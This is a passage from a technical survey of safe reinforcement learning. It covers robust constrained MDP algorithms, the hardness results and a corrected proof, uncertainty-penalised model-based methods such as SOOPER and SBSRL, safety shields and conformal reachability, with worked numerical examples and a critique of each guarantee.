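Rectified robust policy optimization (RRPO), the method of Ma and colleagues, extends CRPO, the method without multipliers described earlier. It adds a target $d_0$, the reward of the last policy it accepted. Each round starts by estimating the worst-case reward and the worst-case total for every constraint. There are then three cases:

- If a constraint is violated by more than a tolerance $\delta$, the algorithm takes a natural policy gradient step to improve that constraint.
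- If the constraints hold but the reward is more than $\delta$ below the target, it takes a step to increase the reward.
- If the policy passes both tests, the algorithm saves it and sets the target to its reward.

As published, the algorithm does not change the policy in the last case, so it would stop at the first policy it accepts. An implementation presumably takes a reward step there too, as CRPO does.

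The guarantee depends on the set's diameter $c$, the largest total-variation distance between two of its models at any state-action pair. After $T$ rounds, the loss of worst-case reward and the worst-case violation are both at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+c.$$

The proof assumes that the estimates are accurate to order $1/\sqrt T$ and that every policy visits every state often enough under its worst model. The value of $c$ is 0.1 for the machine and 0.5 for the two-state example.

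Ma and colleagues added the term $c$ after reviewers' comments exposed an error in an earlier version. The term weakens the result considerably because running more rounds does not reduce it. The simulation lemma implies that a method that ignores robustness and solves the CMDP for any one model in the set also has an error of order $c$. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that plain CRPO should have a bound of the same form. The theorem therefore does not show that RRPO is safer than a non-robust method.

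The experiments give better evidence for that. On a 4-by-6 grid, an agent had to reach a target while keeping its expected cost for hitting obstacles or the boundary below 0.2. Its moves were reliable in the training environment, but it sometimes slipped in the test environment. CRPO learned the shortest path, which could break the limit when the agent slipped, while RRPO learned a longer, safer one.

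In the mountain car task, an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and each step at a speed above 0.06 incurs a cost. Both methods reached the goal under normal gravity. When gravity rose from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO had a much lower cost. These tests cover only a few chosen disturbances, so they do not establish safety under every model in the set.

### The epigraph method and its correction

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, claimed a stronger result, with an error that could be made as small as desired. They had noticed that multiplier methods can get stuck even with the right multiplier. If the reward and a constraint have different worst-case models, their gradients can cancel at a poor policy, so that no small change appears to improve it.

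Their method guesses a worst-case reward $y$ and tests whether some policy can achieve it. For one constraint, in the notation used here, the test computes

$$\min_\pi\ \max\Big\{\,y-\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J_r(\pi,P),\ \ \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J_c(\pi,P)-d\,\Big\}.$$

If the result is zero or less, some feasible policy guarantees a reward of at least $y$. Bisection then finds the highest such $y$. For the machine with the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, a guess of 1.05 passes and a guess of 1.10 fails, which narrows the search around 1.084. Each gradient step in the inner problem works only on the larger of the two terms, so their gradients are never added and cannot cancel.

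The claimed bound was on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ policy evaluations, but the proof wrongly assumed that a policy is optimal for the inner problem if no small change can improve it. According to an erratum now on the paper's first page, the main result is incorrect.

The 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues gives a counterexample with three states, two actions and two possible models. Always choosing one action has a worst-case total cost of 0.505, while always choosing the other has a worst-case total cost of 0.1. But every small change to the first policy makes it worse, so gradient steps that start there stay nearby.

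The same paper proves that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard even with an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, and so is deciding whether any policy is feasible. A better algorithm is therefore unlikely to solve the general problem efficiently. Although rectangularity makes a given policy easy to check, finding a good one remains hard. The hardness also suggests that a better proof alone would not remove RRPO's error term $c$.

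Gradient methods do work for some robust problems, for example when each policy has a single worst transition model and the process can start in any state. For the machine, the same model is also worst for every policy, in both the objective and the constraints, so the operator only needs to solve the CMDP for that model.

### Policies that remember

Most of these results concern stationary policies, which are enough in an ordinary CMDP but not in a robust one. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) show this with a three-step example in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*. The process first moves to one of two states, left or right, each with a nominal probability of one half. Left earns one unit of reward, and right earns one unit of utility. Both lead to a final state, where the controller chooses to earn one more unit of either reward or utility. The constraint requires the worst-case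 expected utility to be at least 1.

A controller that remembers the path can choose utility after left and reward after right, collecting exactly one unit of each whatever the true probabilities are. If the probability of left can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a controller that forgets the path must choose utility with probability 0.6, in case right is unlikely. If left is unlikely instead, its expected reward is only $0.4+0.4=0.8$. With a known probability of one half, both controllers would have an expected reward of 1.

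Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add the remaining utility requirement to the state. They report that, for horizon $H$, on the order of $|S||A|H^5/\epsilon^2$ simulator samples are enough to keep both reward loss and constraint violation below $\epsilon$.

Their algorithm, however, tries to meet the remaining requirement in expectation from every state it reaches. The original constraint is looser, because extra utility on one branch can make up for a shortfall on another. The algorithm can therefore miss the optimum when gaining utility means giving up little reward on one branch and much more on the other, which casts doubt on the claim that it solves the original problem in general.

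### The price of robustness

Critics of robust planning object that it gives up too much reward to guard against unlikely models, but the amount depends on the problem. The table shows the machine's robust policies for sets in which the fast breakdown probability ranges from 0.5 to different upper limits.

| Upper end of the set | Probability of running fast | Guaranteed reward | Reward if the truth is 0.5 |
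|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.444 | 1.156 | 1.156 |
| 0.6 | 0.356 | 1.084 | 1.113 |
| 0.7 | 0.296 | 1.037 | 1.083 |
| 1.0 | 0.198 | 0.958 | 1.031 |

Planning against even the widest of these sets lowers the reward by only about 11 percent if the true value is 0.5, partly because a broken machine works again after one step. If the set also included the rare, irreparable failure from an earlier section, no policy could meet the limit of 0.2 at a discount factor of 0.999.

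Evaluating each quantity under its own worst model makes the policy even more cautious. In the two-state example, the robust policy is planned for both $p=0.25$ and $p=0.75$, although $p$ has only one value. If that value is 0.5, the policy earns 1.789 and accumulates nearly twice the required constraint total. A policy planned for $p=0.5$ could earn 1.889.

One alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret, the largest difference between a policy's reward and the best possible reward for the same model. This gives less weight to models in which every policy does badly. But *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising regret is NP-hard even without constraints and with $(s,a)$-rectangular sets, a case in which minimising the worst-case cost is tractable.

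### Where the set comes from

A robust guarantee holds only if the true model is in the set, and the theorems assume that it is. Ganguly and Ghosh estimate the centre of their set from samples but assume that its radius is known. Zhang and colleagues chose their robustness levels by hand.

For a finite problem, the operator can build the set from data. If 738 fast steps give a breakdown frequency of 0.55, then by Hoeffding's inequality the interval from 0.5 to 0.6 is a valid 95 percent confidence interval. The robust policy then meets the expected-cost limit with at least 95 percent confidence.

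Such an interval accounts only for sampling error, not for changes in the machine after a year of wear or differences between a real machine and the simulator that produced the data. To cover those, an engineer has to widen the set using knowledge that is not in the samples. If the fast breakdown probability rises to 0.7 and the set stops at 0.6, the robust policy has a cost of 0.220 and breaks the limit.

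## What remains when continuous dynamics are learned?

A learner can still aim to keep its expected cost within the limit in every episode, but it needs a safe policy to start from and a valid bound on its model's errors. For continuous systems, that bound depends on an assumption about how smooth the true dynamics are, which the proofs make for kernel models. Most tests on complex robots instead use neural networks, whose error bounds have no such proof.

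### From counts to fitted functions

Because counting transitions does not work with continuous states, the operator fits a function $f$ that predicts the next state from the present state and action:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+\omega_t,$$

where $\omega_t$ is random noise. The table shows what replaces the main ingredients of the finite-state guarantees.

| Finite states | Learned continuous dynamics |
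|---|---|
| Observed frequency of each transition | Fitted prediction of the next state |
| Confidence interval for each probability | Error band around the prediction, valid if $f$ is smooth enough |
| Number of states in the sample count | A measure of how complex $f$ can be |
| Exact solution by linear programming | Approximate policy optimisation |
| Known safe policy, in some methods | Known safe policy, or a known safe set of states |

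Small prediction errors can grow during a simulated run. Suppose each prediction is off by up to $e$, and the dynamics can multiply the distance between two states by up to $L$ per step. After $h$ steps, the predicted state can be off by up to $e(1+L+\dots+L^{h-1})$. With $e=0.01$ and $L=1.1$, this bound is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. With $L=0.9$, it never exceeds 0.1.

The model's predictions are also least reliable far from the data. Optimisation favours actions whose risk the model underestimates, so a policy trained in the model tends to enter these regions unless training penalises uncertainty.

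### Smoothness as a source of information

Giving the machine a dial instead of two speeds shows how smoothness helps. With the dial set to $u$, between 0 and 1, the machine earns $1+u$ per working step and breaks with probability $0.1+0.4u$. The best constant setting is $4/9$, where the breakdown probability is 0.278 and the broken share is exactly 0.2.

The operator knows only that the probability is 0.1 at setting 0 and rises by at most 0.5 per unit of the dial, so any setting up to 0.356 is certain to be safe. If the operator runs the machine at 0.356 long enough to learn that the probability there is 0.242, the range known to be safe extends to 0.427, and another test extends it to 0.441. With a looser bound of 2 per unit, two tests would extend the range only to 0.217.

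If the assumed bound is too low, the guarantee fails. For example, a resonance might make the breakdown probability jump to 0.5 above setting 0.3. The first test at 0.356 would then have a cost of 0.310. If the only dangerous settings were those between 0.2 and 0.3, the operator could never safely get past them, even if there were better settings above 0.3.

The bound on the dial's slope is a Lipschitz condition. The proofs also use a kernel, a function $k(z,z')$ that specifies how similar the outcomes of two state-action pairs $z$ and $z'$ should be. Each kernel defines a space of functions and a norm on that space, which is larger for functions that vary in ways the kernel makes unlikely. The proofs usually assume that the norm of every component of $f$ is at most a known number $B$.

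A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses the kernel to turn data into a prediction $\mu_n(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(z)$. The standard deviation is small near the data and larger elsewhere. If the norm bound holds and the noise is Gaussian, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true function satisfies

$$|f_j(z)-\mu_{n,j}(z)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(z)$$

for every component $j$, every $z$ and every episode $n$. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the factor

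$$\beta_n=B+\sqrt{2\big(\Gamma_n+1+\ln(d_S/\delta)\big)},$$

where $d_S$ is the number of state variables. The information gain $\Gamma_n$ measures how much the data collected by episode $n$ could reduce uncertainty about $f$, and it is larger for kernels that allow more complex functions. With $B=1$, $\Gamma_n=5$, one state variable and 95 percent confidence, $\beta_n$ is about 5.2. The band is therefore much wider than the usual two standard deviations, partly because it must hold everywhere at once.

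A model is calibrated if such a band contains the true dynamics, so a model that predicts poorly can still be calibrated if its band is wide enough.

### A penalty for uncertainty

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) uses a calibrated model to keep a learner within its cost limit. Its algorithm, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), starts with a safe prior policy $\hat\pi$, which might come from a simulator or old data.

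To know when $\hat\pi$ is safe, the learner would like to compute its highest expected cost over all functions in the band. This is intractable, so SOOPER simulates $\hat\pi$ with the predicted dynamics $\mu_n$ and adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each step:

$$c(s,a)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s,a)\|,\qquad \lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the kernel. Wendl and colleagues prove that the penalised cost is at least as high as the worst case over the band.

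The noise appears in the denominator because, for a given prediction error, more noise makes the next-state distributions overlap more. If two predictions differ by 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total-variation distance between the distributions is only 0.04. The simulation lemma then bounds the error in expected cost by 0.36 at a discount factor of 0.9, even if the dynamics are unstable. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the distributions hardly overlap and the bound is vacuous.

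The penalty can be very conservative. With $\bar C=1$, a discount factor of 0.9, one state variable, noise of 0.1 and the $\beta$ of 5.2 above, $\lambda$ is about 940. If the prior policy's cost is 0.117 below the limit, as for the always-slow machine, the penalty exceeds this margin unless $\sigma_n$ is below about 0.00012. Getting $\sigma_n$ that low at a single state-action pair takes more than 600,000 observations, although data from similar pairs also count.

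### Switching to the prior policy

During an episode, SOOPER follows a learned policy $\pi_n$ but tests each proposed action. Let $Q_n(s,a)$ be the penalised expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\hat\pi$ from then on. The learner takes the action at step $t$ only if

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)+\gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Otherwise it switches to $\hat\pi$. The sum is the cost this run has already incurred, so the decision depends on the past as well as the present state. In this test and the example below, costs are discounted totals without the factor $1-\gamma$.

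The learner trains $\pi_n$ in simulation. A simulated run ends whenever this test would fail, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that $\hat\pi$ would still earn. A policy therefore scores better if it earns more than $\hat\pi$ without triggering the switch. Training needs no cost constraint, so standard reinforcement learning methods apply. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the learner to collect data that shrink the band and permit more actions.

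Wendl and colleagues state two theorems, both of which assume Gaussian noise, the kernel bound, and Lipschitz dynamics, rewards and costs. Both also assume a prior policy that meets the limit for every model in the initial band and incurs no more cost than the optimal policy from any state. The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within $d$ in every episode.

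The safety proof appears to have a gap. Suppose the limit is 1 and the model is exact. The first action that $\pi_n$ proposes leads, with equal probability, to a state where every policy costs another 1.8 or to one where $\hat\pi$ costs nothing. The expected cost of this action followed by $\hat\pi$ is 0.9, so the test allows it. After the lucky outcome the run has cost nothing so far, and the test also allows a further action that costs 0.95. The expected cost of the whole procedure is then

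$$0.5\times1.8+0.5\times0.95=1.375.$$

The proof bounds the cost of $\hat\pi$ averaged over both outcomes, but the learner follows $\hat\pi$ only after the unlucky one. The example has two outcomes for simplicity, but Gaussian noise with smooth costs can produce the same effect. The remaining budgets used earlier to restore Bellman's principle avoid the problem because the budgets for the possible next states average to the discounted requirement. In SOOPER, by contrast, lucky runs can use up a margin that was needed to offset unlucky ones. The effect should be small when the noise hardly changes the future cost.

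The other theorem bounds the total loss of reward over $N$ episodes by a quantity of order

$$\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\sqrt N.$$

The proof splits the loss into a part from planning with an inexact model and a part from switching to $\hat\pi$ when the optimal policy would have been safe. Both shrink as the band narrows. The theorem also bounds the loss during learning, whereas earlier methods with a separate exploration phase had guarantees only for the final policy.

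The average loss per episode goes to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. Even if $\Gamma$ were just $\ln N$, the bound on the average loss, ignoring constants, would be about 10 after a million episodes and 0.1 after $10^{12}$. The theorem also assumes that the optimal policy's cost is strictly below the limit. The machine's optimal policy has a cost of exactly 0.2, which is the limit, so the learner would have to be compared with a policy whose cost is slightly lower.

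### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. They trained the prior policies under altered dynamics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then continued learning under the true dynamics. Over five random seeds, SOOPER met the limit throughout learning in every task. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the limit. The comparison included CRPO and a primal-dual method, neither of which guarantees safety during learning.

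SOOPER was also tested on a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward over five repetitions while keeping the measured cost within the limit. In another experiment, the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded transitions of the real car, and the cost again stayed within the limit during learning.

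When SOOPER trained without early termination in simulation, its costs remained high in the cart-pole and race car tasks, because training gave the learner no signal that it was triggering the prior policy. With the radius of a navigation goal halved from 0.3 to 0.15, learners that started from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes, but SOOPER succeeded by starting from the policy for the larger goal. SOOPER also stayed within the limits when random disturbances of up to 0.25 changed its actions, which range from −1 to 1, although the theorems do not cover this kind of noise.

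The theorem concerns discounted expected costs, but in the tests the researchers averaged undiscounted costs over 128 runs, unless stated otherwise. The cost of hitting a tyre is the car's kinetic energy, so a limit above zero permits light contact.

### Learning without resets

SOOPER starts each episode from a new initial state, which is often impractical outside a laboratory. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that runs once, without interruption. The constraint is also stricter than a CMDP's limit on an average, because every state and action must stay within set bounds, with high probability over the whole run.

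The method starts from a set of states where the controller can keep the system safe. It accepts a plan only if the system would stay within the bounds and return to this set under every function in the band and every possible noise value. Among the accepted plans, it looks for one that would reach an uncertain state under at least one function in the band.

Such a plan provides information whether or not the prediction is right. The learner collects data at the uncertain state if the system reaches it, and discovers an error in the model if the system ends up elsewhere. Because the controller replans as it goes, it must be able to return to the safe set but rarely has to.

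Prajapat and colleagues prove that, after finitely many model updates, the learner knows the dynamics well enough to find a nearly optimal plan. They use a kernel bound and Lipschitz conditions, and require bounded noise. The tolerance cannot be smaller than a multiple of the noise bound. The guarantee covers only plans that the learner can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. For a common smooth kernel, the amount of data needed is close to the theoretical minimum.

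This approach has no solution for the original machine if "broken" counts as a forbidden state, because every speed carries some risk of a breakdown. It suits systems where a controller can keep a physical distance from obstacles, such as the drones and racing cars the researchers tested it on.

### Sampling plausible models

LAMBDA, which Yarden As and colleagues published in 2022, was an earlier attempt to solve CMDPs with learned models of continuous systems. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, finding the worst case over plausible models was intractable, so LAMBDA approximated it with heuristics that lost the theoretical guarantees, and it could violate constraints during learning. Its 2025 successor, ActSafe, first explores within the set of safe policies without regard to reward, then switches to maximising reward. It is guaranteed to stay safe during learning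 and to find a good final policy, but its rewards can be poor while it explores.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the worst case with a finite sample of models. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ random functions from the Gaussian process before learning starts and clips them to the error band as data arrive. Before each episode, it searches for a policy that meets a slightly lowered limit under all $M$ functions. If one of these functions is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, the policy is safe for the real system.

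SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint, by requiring the expected uncertainty along a run to exceed a chosen level. This constraint has no effect when the policy with the highest predicted reward is already informative enough. When no safe policy can meet it, the learner stops exploring and returns the best safe policy it has found. The number of episodes before exploration stops is proportional to $\Gamma^3/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. As with the dial, the final policy is nearly optimal only among those the learner can reach safely.

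The proof requires a very large sample of models. For a horizon of 100 steps, costs of up to 1 per step, noise of 0.1, four state variables and an initial safety margin of 10 in total cost, $\zeta$ must be below 0.00005. A random function is extremely unlikely to be that close to the truth everywhere. Even if it had a 5 percent chance of staying within $\zeta$ of the prior mean in each component, the formula with $B=1$ would require about 3.5 million functions for 95 percent confidence.

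The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30. The researchers also replaced the constraints with fixed penalties during planning, and in their main tests they drew a new prediction at every step instead of following one function through the whole run. The table compares this shortcut with the construction in the proof. Returns are negative because the tasks penalise distance from a target position, and each entry is an average over five seeds.

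| Task | Sampling method | Final return | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | As in the proof | −190.3 | 0 |
| Pendulum | Fresh prediction at every step | −185.5 | 0 |
| Cart-pole | As in the proof | −274.8 | 0 |
| Cart-pole | Fresh prediction at every step | −274.8 | 0 |

Enforcing the limit only for the average prediction led to violations in both tasks, which supports planning for several models at once. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes exploring. These small tests show that far fewer samples than the theorem requires can be enough, but they don't show how to choose the number for a new system.

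### Neural ensembles

Computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations. For the 25,000 transitions recorded from the race car, this means on the order of 16 trillion operations. The car's controller also uses recent measurements and commands to compensate for delays, which gives the model 45 input variables.

Wendl and colleagues and the race car version of SBSRL therefore replace $\sigma_n$ with the spread of predictions from an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data. This can work well in practice, but the kernel theorem does not apply. Networks with a similar design can make the same wrong prediction in a region without data, and their small spread then removes the penalty where it is needed.

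*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes its ensemble version as a heuristic that its theorems do not cover. The ensemble has only five networks, and there is no guarantee that any of them is close to the true dynamics. Wendl and colleagues report that their ensembles gave reliable uncertainty estimates. An engineer can test such estimates by comparing the spread of the networks' predictions with their actual errors on new data, but this shows little about states the system has never visited.

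The measured results are nevertheless encouraging. The SBSRL ensemble controlled the same kind of race car for 75 episodes in each of three repetitions. It improved on its initial policy and kept the collision cost within a limit of 15, which allowed minor contact with the tyres. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. In simulation, SBSRL stayed within the limits in 25 runs per task (five initial models with five repetitions each). However, the data for those initial models came from a policy that may have been unsafe, so the results cover safe learning only after that stage.

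### Checking actions before taking them

Even with a perfectly calibrated model, the constraint limits only an average. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, considers this unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses, where a single failure can be catastrophic. Many CMDP methods also ensure that the average stays within its limit only once learning has converged. SOOPER and SBSRL address the lack of assurance during learning, but they still constrain only an average, and both papers leave constraints on individual states for future work.

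Goodall's alternative is a shield, which checks every action that a learned policy proposes. It needs a backup controller and a set of safe states that this controller never leaves. For each proposed action, the shield uses a Gaussian process to predict an ellipsoid of likely states at each of the next $N$ steps, assuming the backup controller takes over after that action. The shield allows the action if all the ellipsoids lie within the safety bounds and the last one lies inside the backup controller's safe set. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately.

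Each check has a permitted failure probability, and these probabilities add up over the episode. With 0.0001 per step and 1,000 steps, the shield is designed to keep an episode safe with probability at least 0.9. The table compares the shield with two common CMDP methods, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and a multiplier method (PPO-Lag). Each entry gives the average return, followed by the proportion of safe runs at the end of training.

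| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with a target speed | 30.7; 1.000 | 152.0; 0.980 | 171.0; 0.811 |
| Mountain car | 91.3; 1.000 | −30.4; 0.995 | 73.2; 0.884 |
| Navigation, harder obstacle | 22.9; 1.000 | 15.3; 0.939 | 34.2; 0.000 |
| Hopping robot | 1000; 1.000 | 1005; 0.976 | 624; 0.000 |

The shield was safe in all ten of Goodall's tasks at the end of training, although violations occurred early on, before the model was calibrated. The comparison with the CMDP methods isn't quite fair, as Goodall acknowledges, because they had no backup controller. Safety can also become trivial. With the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the robot earned the full reward for staying upright without using the learned policy.

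The guarantee assumes Lipschitz dynamics, a calibrated Gaussian process and a nearly Gaussian distribution of future states. It also assumes that someone has already found the backup controller and its safe set, which requires some knowledge of the dynamics. For the hopping robot, Goodall derived the controller from the simulator.

The stated probabilities may also be too high. The shield sets the size of each ellipsoid using a one-dimensional normal distribution. With four state variables and a permitted failure probability of 0.00001, the ellipsoid leaves out about 0.11 percent of a four-dimensional normal distribution, roughly a hundred times the intended amount.

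### Reachable states without smoothness

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) avoids the smoothness assumption by measuring prediction errors directly. Its method, ReCORS, uses a neural network to predict a whole run from its starting state. It then compares these predictions with real runs that were not used to train the network and scores each run by its largest error. With 900 such runs and a target of 90 percent, the 811th smallest score sets the width of a tube around the predicted path.

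This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees that a new run stays inside the tube with probability at least 0.9, averaged over starting states and calibration data. The guarantee holds for any dynamics and any network, provided the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. If the tube never includes an unsafe state, the run is also safe with probability at least 0.9, averaged in the same way.

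To cover unknown starting states, the researchers check the tubes from 2,000 new ones and allow for sampling error. With their settings, the verified probability of safety can't exceed

$$\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{4000}}\right)\times0.9\times0.95=0.83,$$

even if every tube is safe. The method is therefore far from certifying the very low failure rates that critical uses demand, unless the user chooses a stricter target and collects more data.

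The theorem also assumes 90 percent coverage from every fixed starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average across starting states. That guarantee could hold even if the tube always failed from the hardest tenth of them. Subtracting the 10 percent failure rate from the proportion of safe tubes would avoid the theorem's assumption. If every tube were safe, this would give a lower bound of about 0.87 on the probability of safety, after allowing for sampling error.

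On seven test tasks, ReCORS usually had the strongest verified safety. On the cart-pole, it gave high guarantees for at least 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods gave useful ones beyond 20. In the drone tasks, some of those methods had similar guarantees, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

Conformal reachability verifies a policy after training but does not make the training itself safe. ReCORS begins with random actions and later collects data with policies that it has not yet verified. A changed policy visits different states, so certifying it requires calibrating again.

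Shielding and reachability therefore give more direct protection than a limit on average cost, but both need a valid error bound. The shield's bound comes from assumptions about the dynamics, while the ReCORS bound comes from calibration runs that must resemble future ones. If the machine wears out after calibration, its new runs come from a different distribution and the 90 percent guarantee no longer holds.
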